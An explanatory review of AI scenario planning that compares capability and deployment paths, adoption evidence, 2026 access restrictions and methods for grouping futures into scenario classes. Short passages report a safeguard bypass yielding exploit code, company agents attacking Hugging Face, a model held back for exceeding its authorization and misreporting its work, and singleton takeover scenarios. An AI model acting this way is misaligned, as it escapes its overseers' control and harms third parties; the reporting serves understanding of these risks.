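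Much of the dispute depends on which obstacles better AI would remove. More capable systems will spread quickly if firms are holding back because current ones make mistakes and cannot learn how a particular office works, but capability will help much less if the obstacles are licences, liability and buildings. The obstacles probably differ between industries. A small software company can hire a remote worker in a week, while a hospital that wanted an AI surgeon would need a robot, a regulator's permission and an insurer. A scenario with one speed of adoption for the whole economy leaves out this difference.

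The distinction matters because people may now disagree more about deployment than about capability. In her post for Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI now expect AGI very soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the real world. A set of scenarios that varied only the date of AGI would group these people with those who expect catastrophe within a few years.

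### What adoption figures can show

Surveys of firms can track AI adoption, but the results depend heavily on the question asked. In a hypothetical example, a statistical office asks firms of every size whether they use AI, and the share answering yes rises from 20 to 26 percent in a year. At that rate, half of all firms would use AI four years later, though technologies seldom spread at a constant rate.

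A second invented survey covers only large companies and asks about AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The share of companies using agents beyond a trial rises from 25 to 40 percent in a year, but the share seeing any effect on profit does not change.

The two surveys would be hard to compare. The first counts a firm as a user however little it uses AI, while the second leaves out small firms and has a stricter definition of use. Neither measures how much of a firm's work AI does. Surveys could find that 40 percent of firms use AI in each of two economies, even if AI drafts a few emails in one and does half the accounting in the other.

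Both sides of the dispute could accept the second result. More companies would be using agents, but the number seeing an effect of AI on their profits would not have risen, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect while firms are still reorganising. Economists call this kind of pattern the productivity J-curve. Firms first spend time and money on training and new ways of working, which can lower measured productivity, and the gains come later. People who expect rapid adoption could say that the agents still needed too much supervision to count as remote employees.

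Experiments summarised by Sarma and colleagues show why a firm's own account of AI's usefulness needs checking. In a randomised trial that the research organisation METR ran in early 2025, experienced software developers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. In an earlier field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants using GPT-4 completed more tasks and did them better when the tasks were within the model's abilities, but did substantially worse on tasks outside them. A study of the Danish labour market found minimal effects from AI up to early 2024.

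All three studies concern systems much weaker than those of late 2026, so they provide little evidence about how useful AI is now. METR's finding still matters for surveys, because managers surveyed about AI's effect may be no better at judging it than the developers were. A forecaster who wants to know which deployment scenario is under way should give the most weight to measured output, less to usage counts, and the least to opinions about AI's benefits.

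Sarma and colleagues doubt that such figures can settle the dispute. Rapid uptake suggests low barriers, while the missing economic gains fit both slow diffusion and the early part of a J-curve. There may be no decisive evidence until systems far more capable than today's meet the same obstacles. Until then, a scenario set should include both slow and fast adoption for at least some of its capability paths.

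### How deployment can jump while capability does not

The size of a jump in deployment, like that of a jump in capability, depends on the previous trend. In the first invented survey, a rise of 6 percentage points in one month would equal a year of progress. This can happen without a jump in capability, because several other things can limit use and then stop limiting it.

Steady gains in reliability can lead to a sudden jump in deployment. Suppose a firm wants AI to process insurance claims, each of which takes 20 steps, but will hand over the work only if the system completes at least 80 percent of claims without a mistake. If the system gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and mistakes are independent, it completes 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, of claims correctly. At 99 percent per step, it completes about 82 percent. Even if accuracy per step rises steadily from 95 to 99 percent,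 the firm goes from not using the system to using it for every claim shortly before accuracy reaches 99 percent.

AI use across the economy jumps only if many firms have nearly the same threshold for adopting it. This can happen when one regulator sets the standard for a whole industry or when many firms do the same kind of work. If a hospital needs almost perfect results and an advertising agency accepts 70 percent accuracy, they will adopt AI at different times as it steadily improves, and total use will rise smoothly.

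Price works in a similar way. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, cost developers $10 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and $50 per million output tokens, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra; Claims Lead Over Claude Fable 5.1*. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20 percent less, at $8 and $40. The cost of a task with a million input tokens and half a million output tokens therefore fell from $35 to $28. A firm that already gets the same task done for $30 would save money by switching to the newer model, but not to the older one.

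The saving may be larger in practice, because OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models need fewer output tokens for demanding tasks. The effect on total use depends on how many tasks are worth doing at the lower price but not at the higher one. Prices can also rise with capability. The Free Press Journal cites independent tracking that put GPT-6 Astra at about 2.5 times the promotional price of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

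A release can raise access much more abruptly. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* on 3 September that a limited set of organisations would get the model that day and that all ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users would get it over the following days. Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that Business customers and Pro subscribers began to receive it a day later. Far more people could use the model on the second day, although it was no more capable than on the first.

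But people can have access to a model without using it much. Most of these customers already had an earlier OpenAI model, so a survey of whether they used AI would have shown little change. A survey of how much of their work they handed over to AI would have shown a jump only if the new model had led them to hand over much more.

Governments can cause the same kind of rise by lifting a legal limit. They can also impose one, and then deployment falls.

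### How deployment fell in 2026

Claude Fable 5 is the clearest case of a fall in deployment. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

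The order required Anthropic to restrict access only for foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company suspended both models for everyone. Access therefore changed between 11 and 13 June while the models' capabilities stayed the same.

Anthropic tested the bypass and reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of the single exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is correct, the abilities the bypass exposed were already available elsewhere, and deployment fell because of what officials feared the model could do.

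The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests, and it stopped the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. But it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those requests instead, so users did not get the newer model for some tasks even though access had recovered almost completely.

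GPT-6 Astra is an example of a different kind of restriction. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI judged that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, which classifies dangerous capabilities. With suitable tools and access, a model at that level can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets, without a human directing it from stage to stage.

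In *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, Forlini (2026) reported that OpenAI was especially cautious after an incident that summer in which its own agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The public version of Astra refuses advanced requests such as writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI planned to relax the limits gradually for vetted users. Customers kept all the access they already had, so deployment still rose, but by less than the model's capability allowed. A single value for Astra's deployment would mislead, because a subscriber could use the model freely to build spreadsheets but not to attack a test server.

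OpenAI went further with the next version, announcing in late September that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Customers kept GPT-6 Astra, so here too deployment did not fall, but it also did not rise when planned. A forecaster who had counted on an October release would have been right about the capability, since the model existed, but wrong about its deployment.

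The delay lasted less than two months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. It also reported that OpenAI had briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. The capability and deployment paths can therefore affect each other, because problems that make a model unsafe to release can also slow the training of its successors.

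GPT-6.2 Astra, available in November, was more capable at cybersecurity than GPT-6 Astra but was deployed with tighter restrictions. Infobae reports an internal OpenAI test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and V8, its JavaScript engine. The new model ran code of the attacker's choice in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Because of such results, OpenAI tightened the default restrictions, and it acknowledges that the new model is less useful than its predecessor for permitted security work.

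The events of 2026 suggest that a deployment parameter should be able to fall as well as rise, and that a scenario should state which users and tasks a restriction affects. They also show that a model is easier to withdraw when fewer parties hold it. The US government could remove Fable 5 from the market with one order because a single company controlled access to it, but it could not have done the same to a model whose weights thousands of people had already downloaded.

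### Combining the two kinds of jump

Capability and deployment can each jump or not, which gives four combinations. Two of the examples below are real and two are invented.

| | No jump in deployment | Jump in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| No jump in capability | Invented: a developer's new model improves on the old one by the usual amount, and customers take it up at the usual pace | Real: Fable 5 goes from no users on 30 June 2026 to worldwide availability on 1 July, with the same underlying model |
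| Jump in capability | Real: AlphaGo breaks the trend in computer Go but remains a research project that changes almost nobody's work | Invented: a new training method adds three years of progress at once, and most of the developer's customers put the resulting model to work within a month |

Whether Fable 5's return counts as a jump depends on the trend used for comparison. It was a jump compared with the weeks of suspension, but it only restored the level of 11 June. A clearer hypothetical example would be a model that a government banned from the start and later permitted.

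The right cell can also depend on the observer. OpenAI's staff had tested Astra before September, so its release changed only deployment for them. A customer who had last used GPT-5.6 Sol saw capability and deployment change on the same day, and could not tell from the release alone whether capability had jumped or had risen smoothly inside the company for months.

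## How are many uncertainties reduced to a few scenario classes?

The parameters discussed so far can produce hundreds of combinations. Planners shorten the list by using only one or two parameters, assessing each parameter separately, deleting combinations that make no sense, or mapping how one outcome leads to another. Each method discards some information and can easily leave out sudden jumps.

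### One parameter or two

The three AGI timelines mentioned earlier vary a single parameter. In *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, Korinek (2023) gives each a probability of more than 10 percent. These minimums don't show which scenario he thinks is most likely. Under business as usual, AI automates some cognitive tasks, and Korinek says the affected workers can move into jobs that are more productive on average. In the 20-year and five-year scenarios, AI eventually performs all human work.

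Korinek's three scenarios depend on whether there is an upper limit to the complexity of the tasks a human brain can do and, if so, when machines reach it. Both AGI scenarios assume that the limit exists and that machines eventually reach it. Business as usual assumes no such limit, so people can keep moving to harder work. In the economic model behind the scenarios, wages at first rise in all three, then collapse in the two AGI scenarios as the economy approaches AGI. Those two scenarios differ mainly in how long governments have to prepare.

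Dates can also make scenarios overlap. *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), slides from the Joint Vienna Institute, lists "AGI within 20 years" and "AGI within 3-5 years". AGI in four years would fit both headings, so a forecaster who used only the headings would count it twice. The slides also describe the slower path as a gradual advance over two decades, which separates the two scenarios.

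A planner can also hold capability fixed and vary deployment. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an International Monetary Fund workshop held in December 2025. Participants assumed rapid technical progress and compared two five-year paths, one in which adoption was uneven and slowed by obstacles, and one in which it accelerated across the economy. This design isolates the effect of adoption, but it can't show how much the lessons depend on the assumption of rapid progress.

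Planners can combine two parameters in a grid. They often take two extremes of each, which gives four scenarios, but they can use more values. For example, Anthropic has divided futures into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic ones according to how hard it is to make AI safe. Combining these with Korinek's three timelines gives nine scenarios. A government considering a ten-year programme of safety research would need both parameters to see that, if safety is hard, the programme would finish well before AGI on the 20-year timeline but five years too late on the shortest one.

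A third parameter with three values would turn the nine cells into 27, and a fourth would make 81. People can usually think through every combination of at most about four to six parameters, depending on how many values each has. If a planner uses only two, whoever writes the stories has to decide everything else, including who leads and whether progress jumps.

### Assessing each parameter separately

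In a 2023 paper, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield asked whether European Union competition law could still restrain AI companies as the technology advanced. They used five parameters. Four had three values each: the capability of AI, the speed of its development, its most important input, and the number of leading actors. The fifth had six values and covered both whether those actors were companies or states and whether they competed or cooperated. That made 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations, too many to analyse, so they took the parameters one at a time.

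An earlier version of their analysis, Verfassungsblog's *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), has six parameters. For each of them, Hua and Belfield consider how a change would affect enforcement if everything else stayed the same:

- Capability: enforcement is harder when AI is very capable, because a company could use it to conceal a cartel.
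- Speed: enforcement is harder when development is fast, because a fine several years later can't bring back competitors that have already closed.
- Scarce input: enforcement is easier when computing power is the bottleneck, because regulators can measure and transfer it more readily than data or skilled staff.
- Design: enforcement is easier when the system consists of separate services, because regulators can break up the company that owns them.
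- Number of actors: enforcement is easier against one dominant company than against many comparable ones, because its market power is easier to prove.
- Type of actor: enforcement is harder against a state, or a company linked to one, because it may be able to claim immunity.

Six short arguments are much easier to check than 486 scenarios, and a lawyer who disagrees with one can replace it without redoing the rest. But the method misses any effect that depends on two parameters together. For example, a single dominant company could make enforcement easier in a slow takeoff and almost impossible in a fast one. If a competition case takes five years, a regulator can break up the company halfway through a ten-year takeoff, but in a one-year takeoff the company may already be too powerful to break up by the first hearing.

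Hua and Belfield recognise part of this problem, warning that a monopoly might concentrate wealth and power in ways that weaken enforcement. They still conclude that competition law would remain effective in many scenarios, but they assessed parameters individually and never assessed a whole scenario. Their conclusion holds only if the parameters interact weakly, which seems doubtful for speed and market power.

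### General morphological analysis

General morphological analysis keeps all the parameters and reduces the number of combinations. The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed it for problems with many dimensions that are hard to quantify. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) uses it to build ten scenarios for Earth 1,000 years from now, as a guide to what astronomers might look for on other planets. One of its tables lists two kinds of economy, four forms of government and two kinds of society, which give 16 combinations.

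The method has four steps:

1. List the parameters and the values each one can take.
2. Take every pair of values from different parameters and judge whether the two could occur together.
3. Delete every combination that contains an inconsistent pair.
4. Group the remaining combinations into classes.

An invented example shows how this works for AI. A planner chooses four parameters:

- Speed: slow, medium or fast
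- Continuity: smooth, or with a jump
- Diffusion: internal use only, gradual or rapid
- Leaders: one or several

There are 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 combinations. The planner decides that a slow takeoff is inconsistent with internal use only, because no developer could pay for ten years of research without selling anything. This removes four combinations, one for each mixture of continuity and number of leaders. She also decides that rapid diffusion is inconsistent with one leader, because a single company could not supply the whole economy so quickly. This removes six more, one for each mixture of speed and continuity. No combination contains both excluded pairs, because internal use only and rapid diffusion are alternative values of diffusion, so 26 remain.

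| Speed | Internal use only | Gradual diffusion | Rapid diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Medium | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Fast | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The planner still has to group the 26 combinations. Grouping them by speed gives classes of 6, 10 and 10, and grouping them by diffusion gives classes of 8, 12 and 6. The consistency check gives no reason to prefer either grouping. Neither exclusion involved continuity, so 13 of the 26 combinations include a jump, as do half the combinations in each class under either grouping.

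Working with pairs saves effort when there are many parameters. Ten parameters with three values each produce 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs. It saves no effort in this small example, where the four parameters produce 36 combinations and 37 pairs.

The results depend on how strictly the planner judges the pairs. Her second exclusion is disputable, because one company with enough computing power might supply most software firms within months. If she restores that pair, six combinations return and the total rises to 32. Haqq-Misra and colleagues first define inconsistent scenarios as logically impossible or paradoxical, but later say that the check also removes unlikely ones. This much looser test will delete some of the surprises that planners most need to consider.

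Checking pairs can also leave in implausible combinations. One company might keep a system to itself for several years, and several companies might each keep one secret for a few months. But several companies are unlikely to all keep their systems secret for years, since any one of them could start selling. Medium speed, several leaders and internal use only are therefore acceptable in pairs but implausible together. The planner has to notice this herself, and would then remove two more combinations.

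Morphological analysis describes conditions more easily than events. Haqq-Misra and colleagues left out civilisations on the verge of a turning point because they wanted conditions that astronomers could observe. That suited their purpose, but a planner who did the same for AI would leave out the jump and keep only the worlds before and after it.

### Fifteen million combinations and four classes

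In *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) of the US National Intelligence University applied the method to AI on a much larger scale, using 14 parameters. Six concerned the technology, including its capability, its diffusion, the date of advanced AI and the speed of the transition. The others covered competition between countries and companies, the main risks, the developer and its location, and efforts to keep AI safe. Each of the 14 had three or four possible values, which made 15,116,544 combinations.

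Kilian and colleagues asked experts to rate how likely each value was and how much it would affect society and security if it occurred. They recruited from universities, AI companies, organisations that study existential risk, and online forums and conferences on AI safety. They received 79 sets of answers on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many participants found harder to judge. They acknowledge that the sample had a strong Western bias.

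They expressed the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. A fast takeoff scored 0.88 for impact and 0.45 for likelihood, while a slow one scored 0.20 and 0.33. They then paired possibilities and averaged each pair's scores. For example, AGI scored 0.74 for impact and 0.51 for likelihood, and a competitive takeoff scored 0.50 and 0.55, so the pair scored about 0.6 for impact and 0.53 for likelihood.

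After removing duplicate and inconsistent pairs, Kilian and colleagues grouped the remaining 1,120 with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into however many clusters the user chooses. It places a centre for each cluster, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers chose four clusters, matched the values to them and wrote a story for each.

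| Class | Transition and diffusion | Arrival of advanced AI | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Slow and decentralised, as countries turn inward | After more than 40 years | Misuse, especially cyberattacks |
| Accelerating Change | Moderate speed, with several centres of power and dominant technology companies | In 20 to 40 years | Institutions fail to keep up |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Unexpected, through a wide network of individually limited systems | In 20 to 40 years | Goals that people did not intend, and runaway networks |
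| Emergence | Fast and centralised, during an arms race | Within 20 years | Systems that seek power |

The researchers judged Emergence the least likely class and the one with the greatest impact. It includes a sudden jump in which AI starts making much better use of existing computing power. Their transition parameter combines speed with continuity, so it has no value for a slow or moderate takeoff with a sharp break in the trend.

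Kilian and colleagues count the values in their study inconsistently, usually as 47 but sometimes as 42. Their calculation of the number of combinations uses four parameters with four values each and ten with three each. The multiplication is correct, but those values add up to 46, which is also the number defined in the appendix. With a 47th value, there would be about 19 or 20 million combinations.

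The 1,120 pairs are also too many for 46 values, which form only 981 pairs between different parameters. The appendix lists three further scenarios for how superintelligence might emerge. Counting them as a 15th parameter gives 1,119 pairs, one less than 1,120, so the researchers probably included them.

The appendix contains a more serious mistake. It defines the latest period for advanced AI as more than 50 years away, while the results give more than 40, and the accompanying description puts the arrival of such AI before 2040. That description appears to belong to the earliest period. If participants saw it, their ratings of the late date are hard to interpret.

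### What the clusters mean

The likelihood scores are not probabilities, although Kilian and colleagues report them as percentages. The three periods for advanced AI are mutually exclusive, yet their scores were 66, 43 and 42 percent, which add up to 151. The scores can be used to rank the periods, with 20 to 40 years first, but not to estimate the chance of any of them.

Averaging the scores in pairs makes this worse, because adding details to a scenario should make it less probable, and an average doesn't reflect that. If AGI and a competitive takeoff really had probabilities of 0.51 and 0.55 and were independent, the chance of both would be 0.28, but the average is 0.53.

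The average also doesn't show whether two values belong together. With the published scores, the combination of a fast takeoff and advanced AI in more than 40 years averages about 0.61 for impact and 0.44 for likelihood. Widely available AI within 20 years averages 0.59 and 0.46. An algorithm that uses only these scores would probably put the two pairs in the same cluster, although they describe very different futures. The clusters therefore group values with similar ratings, and turning them into coherent worlds depends mostly on the researchers' own judgement.

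Kilian and colleagues also found better evidence about which values belong together by drawing a network of correlations between the ratings. For example, the ratings for a fast takeoff and for AI more than 40 years away had a strong negative correlation. An algorithm with no preset number of groups divided the network into two. One group included fast takeoff, centralised diffusion, an arms race, weak governance and AI within 20 years. The other included cooperation, strong governance, wide diffusion and AI more than 40 years away. The researchers chose the division into four, but this result suggests that participants had two broad pictures of the future in mind.

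Clusters of expert forecasts might be a poor guide to how AI will develop, even if they represent expert opinion perfectly. Experts disagree with each other, and their answers change with the wording of the question, which suggests that they are poor at forecasting AI. If so, the clusters may only group similar errors.

But clusters can be more informative than the forecasts behind them if experts disagree about one hidden factor and agree about its consequences. In a hypothetical survey of 100 experts, fifty think today's methods are enough to build AGI and expect it in 2035, followed by a one-year takeoff. The other fifty think AGI needs a new approach and expect it in 2075, followed by a 20-year takeoff. The average forecast is AGI in 2055 and a takeoff of about ten years, which none of the experts expects. Clustering would recover the two real views. If the experts are right about what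 follows from each answer, one cluster will be close to the truth, even though half of them are wrong about the methods.

This is a good argument for clustering, but it applies only if the researcher keeps each expert's answers together. Kilian and colleagues averaged the ratings across experts before clustering, which removed the link between each expert's answers on date and takeoff speed. Their correlations preserve more of that link.

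The argument also depends on experts agreeing about how the parameters affect one another. Fourteen parameters form 91 pairs, and it would be surprising if experts agreed about most of them. Researchers could test this by asking conditional questions, such as how long takeoff would last if AGI arrived by 2035. If experts agree much more closely on these questions than on dates, the clusters probably reflect a shared understanding of how AI develops. They would still need to vary the wording, because a phrase that shifts people's dates by decades could shift their conditional answers too.

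A planner can also treat a cluster as a hypothesis and estimate its probability later. It then matters less that the cluster came from opinions, provided the scenario is coherent and somebody tests it. But a future that few participants have considered is unlikely to form a cluster, so surveys are a weak way to discover surprises.

### Graphs of linked hypotheses

A morphological table records whether two things can occur together but doesn't show which one causes the other. Some researchers therefore draw graphs with arrows from causes to effects. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) proposes doing this for the routes to human-level AI (HLAI), with each point on the graph representing a scenario. One method it describes, scenario network mapping, typically uses 30 to 50 small scenarios, compared with two to eight in traditional scenario planning.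 About 20 people build the network in a workshop lasting several days.

Gruetzemacher and Paradice wanted graphs partly because an earlier attempt to agree on a single route to human-level AI had failed. Thirteen specialists met in 2009 to draw up a roadmap, but they tended to favour ones that matched their own research, and they produced only a loose map of milestones. A graph can show several routes at once, so the participants would not have had to choose one.

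The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project connected hypotheses with arrows in a graph. Clarke and colleagues identified 26 parameters that affect the chance of an existential catastrophe, either directly or through one another, and modelled each with its own smaller parameters. The graph lets a planner trace a policy's effects.

A small invented graph shows how. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that thieves steal the leading company's model weights. If they succeed, the chance of several comparable leaders is 80 percent, and otherwise it is 40 percent. The overall chance of several leaders is:

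0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52

If better security halves the chance of theft, the result is:

0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.46

The security programme therefore lowers the chance that there will be several leaders by six percentage points. A grid would show the same possible futures but not the size of this effect.

Graphs need many more judgements than this example suggests. If the number of leaders depended on three yes-or-no questions, the planner would need eight conditional probabilities, one for each set of answers. A missing arrow can also mislead the planner, who will be treating two related events as independent but will still get a precise answer. Nobody has seen a transition to advanced AI, so it is hard to know whether the arrows are right. Similarly, safety engineers have largely moved away from simple chains of cause and effect because failures in complex systems often come from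 interactions that such chains leave out.

### Constraints that branch into outcomes

Koichi Takahashi, a researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, started from what might stop machine intelligence from advancing. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, an English translation of a 2018 paper, lists six constraints:

- Autonomy: whether a machine can handle varied and unexpected situations without human instructions.
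- Self-improvement: whether it can design a better version of itself on the same amount of computing power.
- Energy: how much computation physics allows for a given amount of energy.
- Physical infrastructure: how long it takes to test and build new hardware.
- Relative advantage: how far ahead a machine must be to defeat its rivals reliably.
- Locality: how much the speed of light delays a machine whose parts are far apart.

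There are four possible outcomes, depending on which of these constraints hold. In the upper-bound scenario, AI stays below human level because people can build neither an autonomous machine of human ability nor a simpler machine that improves itself to that level. In what Takahashi calls the ecosystem scenario, autonomous machines are possible, but performance stalls before any of them can dominate the rest, and many machines come to depend on one another and on people. Takahashi compares this to the internet, which nobody could now switch off.

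If one machine overcomes every constraint, it gains a decisive strategic advantage and becomes a singleton, a single dominant power. In the multipolar scenario, a singleton remains technically possible, but treaties or other outside factors prevent one from emerging. Which of these two scenarios occurs may depend on whether designers can limit machines' tendency to acquire resources.

The constraints make the reasons for each outcome easier to check than in a survey. For instance, Takahashi estimates that the human brain does about 10¹⁶ calculations a second on about 10 watts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules per calculation. The theoretical minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Physics therefore doesn't rule out an affordable machine that matches the brain, although going far beyond human performance on conventional computers would take a lot of energy.

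His argument about relative advantage supports a future with several powers rather than one. Many prediction problems become exponentially harder as the number of variables grows, so a large increase in computing power improves foresight only slightly. A machine slightly better than its rivals would therefore not reliably beat them. But Takahashi allows that one machine could gain a temporary lead by luck and make it permanent before the others catch up. History may then follow the singleton branch even though the constraints have not changed. It is not obvious how a static table of classes would represent such an accident.

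The four outcomes overlap, although they are on separate branches. Takahashi accepts that the multipolar scenario could count as an ecosystem of superintelligences, differing from other ecosystems only because one member might still gain a decisive advantage. The ecosystem scenario also has versions for machines below, at and above human level. If the multipolar scenario is treated as a variant of the ecosystem scenario, there are three classes, one of which has several variants.

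To keep the branches simple, Takahashi also assumes that technology spreads at a constant rate and that temporary differences in power eventually even out, apart from the occasional accident. These assumptions exclude sudden jumps in deployment. For example, the scheme cannot describe how a model would spread if a government banned it and later permitted it, even if the result were one of the four outcomes.

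## Which classes and variants do published scenario sets use?

Most published scenario sets classify AI futures first by how fast capability improves. Their other criteria vary and include how many developers lead, whether workers are ready, and how people might lose control. Among the main sets, only the two from the British government score adoption separately, so a future in which adoption jumps while capability grows steadily is hard to place in most sets.

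### One scale, from stalled to accelerating

The simplest set varies only the pace of progress. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, wrote it for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The set has four scenarios for 2030:

- Progress Stalls
- Progress Slows
- Progress Continues
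- Progress Accelerates

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* defines capability levels using the OECD's own AI Capability Indicators, which were then in a trial version. Each scenario also has a section on "potential variations", so an unusual kind of slowdown can be a variant within the Progress Slows class.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) presents the same four paths. More than 100 experts contributed to this review of the scientific evidence, which the countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley mandated. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins summarises the stalled path as one on which capabilities plateau and systems remain unreliable.

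Summaries of a scenario set can merge its classes. *International AI safety report 2026*, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the review, says that AI progress could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. This merges the review's first two classes, although a company that builds a data centre might profit if progress slowed and lose money if it stopped.

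The British government's newest set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026), also has three trajectories, in which progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or taken off. Its "slowed" trajectory describes a very different future from the OECD's Progress Stalls, because progress does not stall in any of the three. Even the lowest capability score describes systems substantially better than those of 2026, and AI writes nearly all code by 2030 in both slow scenarios.

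Classes along one scale exclude one another if someone fixes the dividing lines. But they can hide a jump if a forecaster looks only at 2030. For example, capability that did not improve until late 2029 and then caught up in a month would count as Progress Continues.

### Speed and the number of leaders

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the online version of its study "Advanced AI: Possible Futures", calls progress fast if automated AI research drives rapid growth towards fully autonomous, general-purpose agents, and gradual if progress plateaus and gives way to narrower systems. Its second main parameter is concentration, meaning whether development is centralised under a single dominant actor or spread across several competing ones.

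Two parameters with two values each would give four classes, but the Centre has five:

- **Plateau:** AI reaches technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. The endings are "A bright winter" and "Decentralised mayhem".
- **Big AI:** A few companies sell capable agents and tighten their hold on the market. The endings are "The agent economy" and "Silicon blackmail".
- **Diplomacy:** Safety incidents lead governments to cooperate on AI development. The endings are "Licensed utopia" and "Unstable pause".
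- **Arms Race:** The United States and China compete through state-backed projects. One ending leads to acute conflict and the other to a lasting standoff.
- **Takeoff:** Automated research produces artificial superintelligence. One of the two endings has developers spread across more of the world.

Özcan and colleagues acknowledge in the full study that they did not define the two dimensions precisely and that each scenario's position is approximate. For example, the Centre treats Big AI as centralised, although five American companies dominate the market and three of them are closely matched at first. If centralised strictly meant having a single dominant actor, the scenario would count as decentralised.

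The endings are variants, and they can differ in whether progress jumps. In the Plateau story, an invented company called FrontierAI starts a training run in early 2027 with five times the computing power of any public model. In "A bright winter", the new system is only modestly better and investors lose interest. In "Decentralised mayhem", the new system is markedly better, and a rival releases the weights of a comparable model four months later. By December 2027, a research collective has removed that model's safeguards, and uncensored copies soon spread online. This variant is still classed as Plateau, although it includes an unexpected gain in capability and then a sudden spread of dangerous tools.

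The Centre's researchers derived their classes by applying morphological analysis to the nine yes-or-no parameters mentioned earlier, ruling out combinations they considered implausible. For example, they rejected an arms race without automated AI research because they thought AI would become a national security priority only with the rapid gains from that research.

The Centre for Future Generations excluded some combinations for reasons that had little to do with plausibility. For example, it thought powerful open models could plausibly exist without large-scale misuse, but left that case out because misuse mattered more for policy. The researchers then grouped the remaining combinations into ten initial narratives and revised them further in response to comments from a panel of 20 outside experts. The standoff in Arms Race, for instance, came from feedback that governments might avoid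 direct conflict. The final classes are therefore the result of a good deal of editing as well as the morphological analysis.

The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) describes four futures for jobs in 2030. It classifies them by how far AI advances and by a different second parameter, how ready the workforce is. In the first, Supercharged Progress, AI advances exponentially and workforce readiness is widespread. The second parameter suits employers, who can train their staff but have little influence over the speed of AI research.

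### Scores on several parameters

The UK Government Office for Science has produced two sets of AI scenarios for 2030. It wrote the first quickly for the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The second, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation.

Taking only the extremes of these five parameters gives 32 combinations. The researchers discarded those they found implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative:

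- **Unpredictable Advanced AI:** Highly capable open-source models cause serious harm through accidents and misuse.
- **AI Disrupts the Workforce:** Technology companies control capable but narrow systems, which begin to replace workers.
- **AI "Wild West":** Many organisations run moderately capable systems, and malicious tools multiply.
- **Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge:** Very general systems spread rapidly, and one may be too general for anyone to evaluate fully.
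- **AI Disappoints:** Capability improves more slowly than many people expected, and investors look elsewhere.

The Office replaced these in June 2026. Its researchers separated job displacement from adoption, because firms can use a lot of AI without dismissing many people. The narratives of the new scenarios give these scores:

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
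|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

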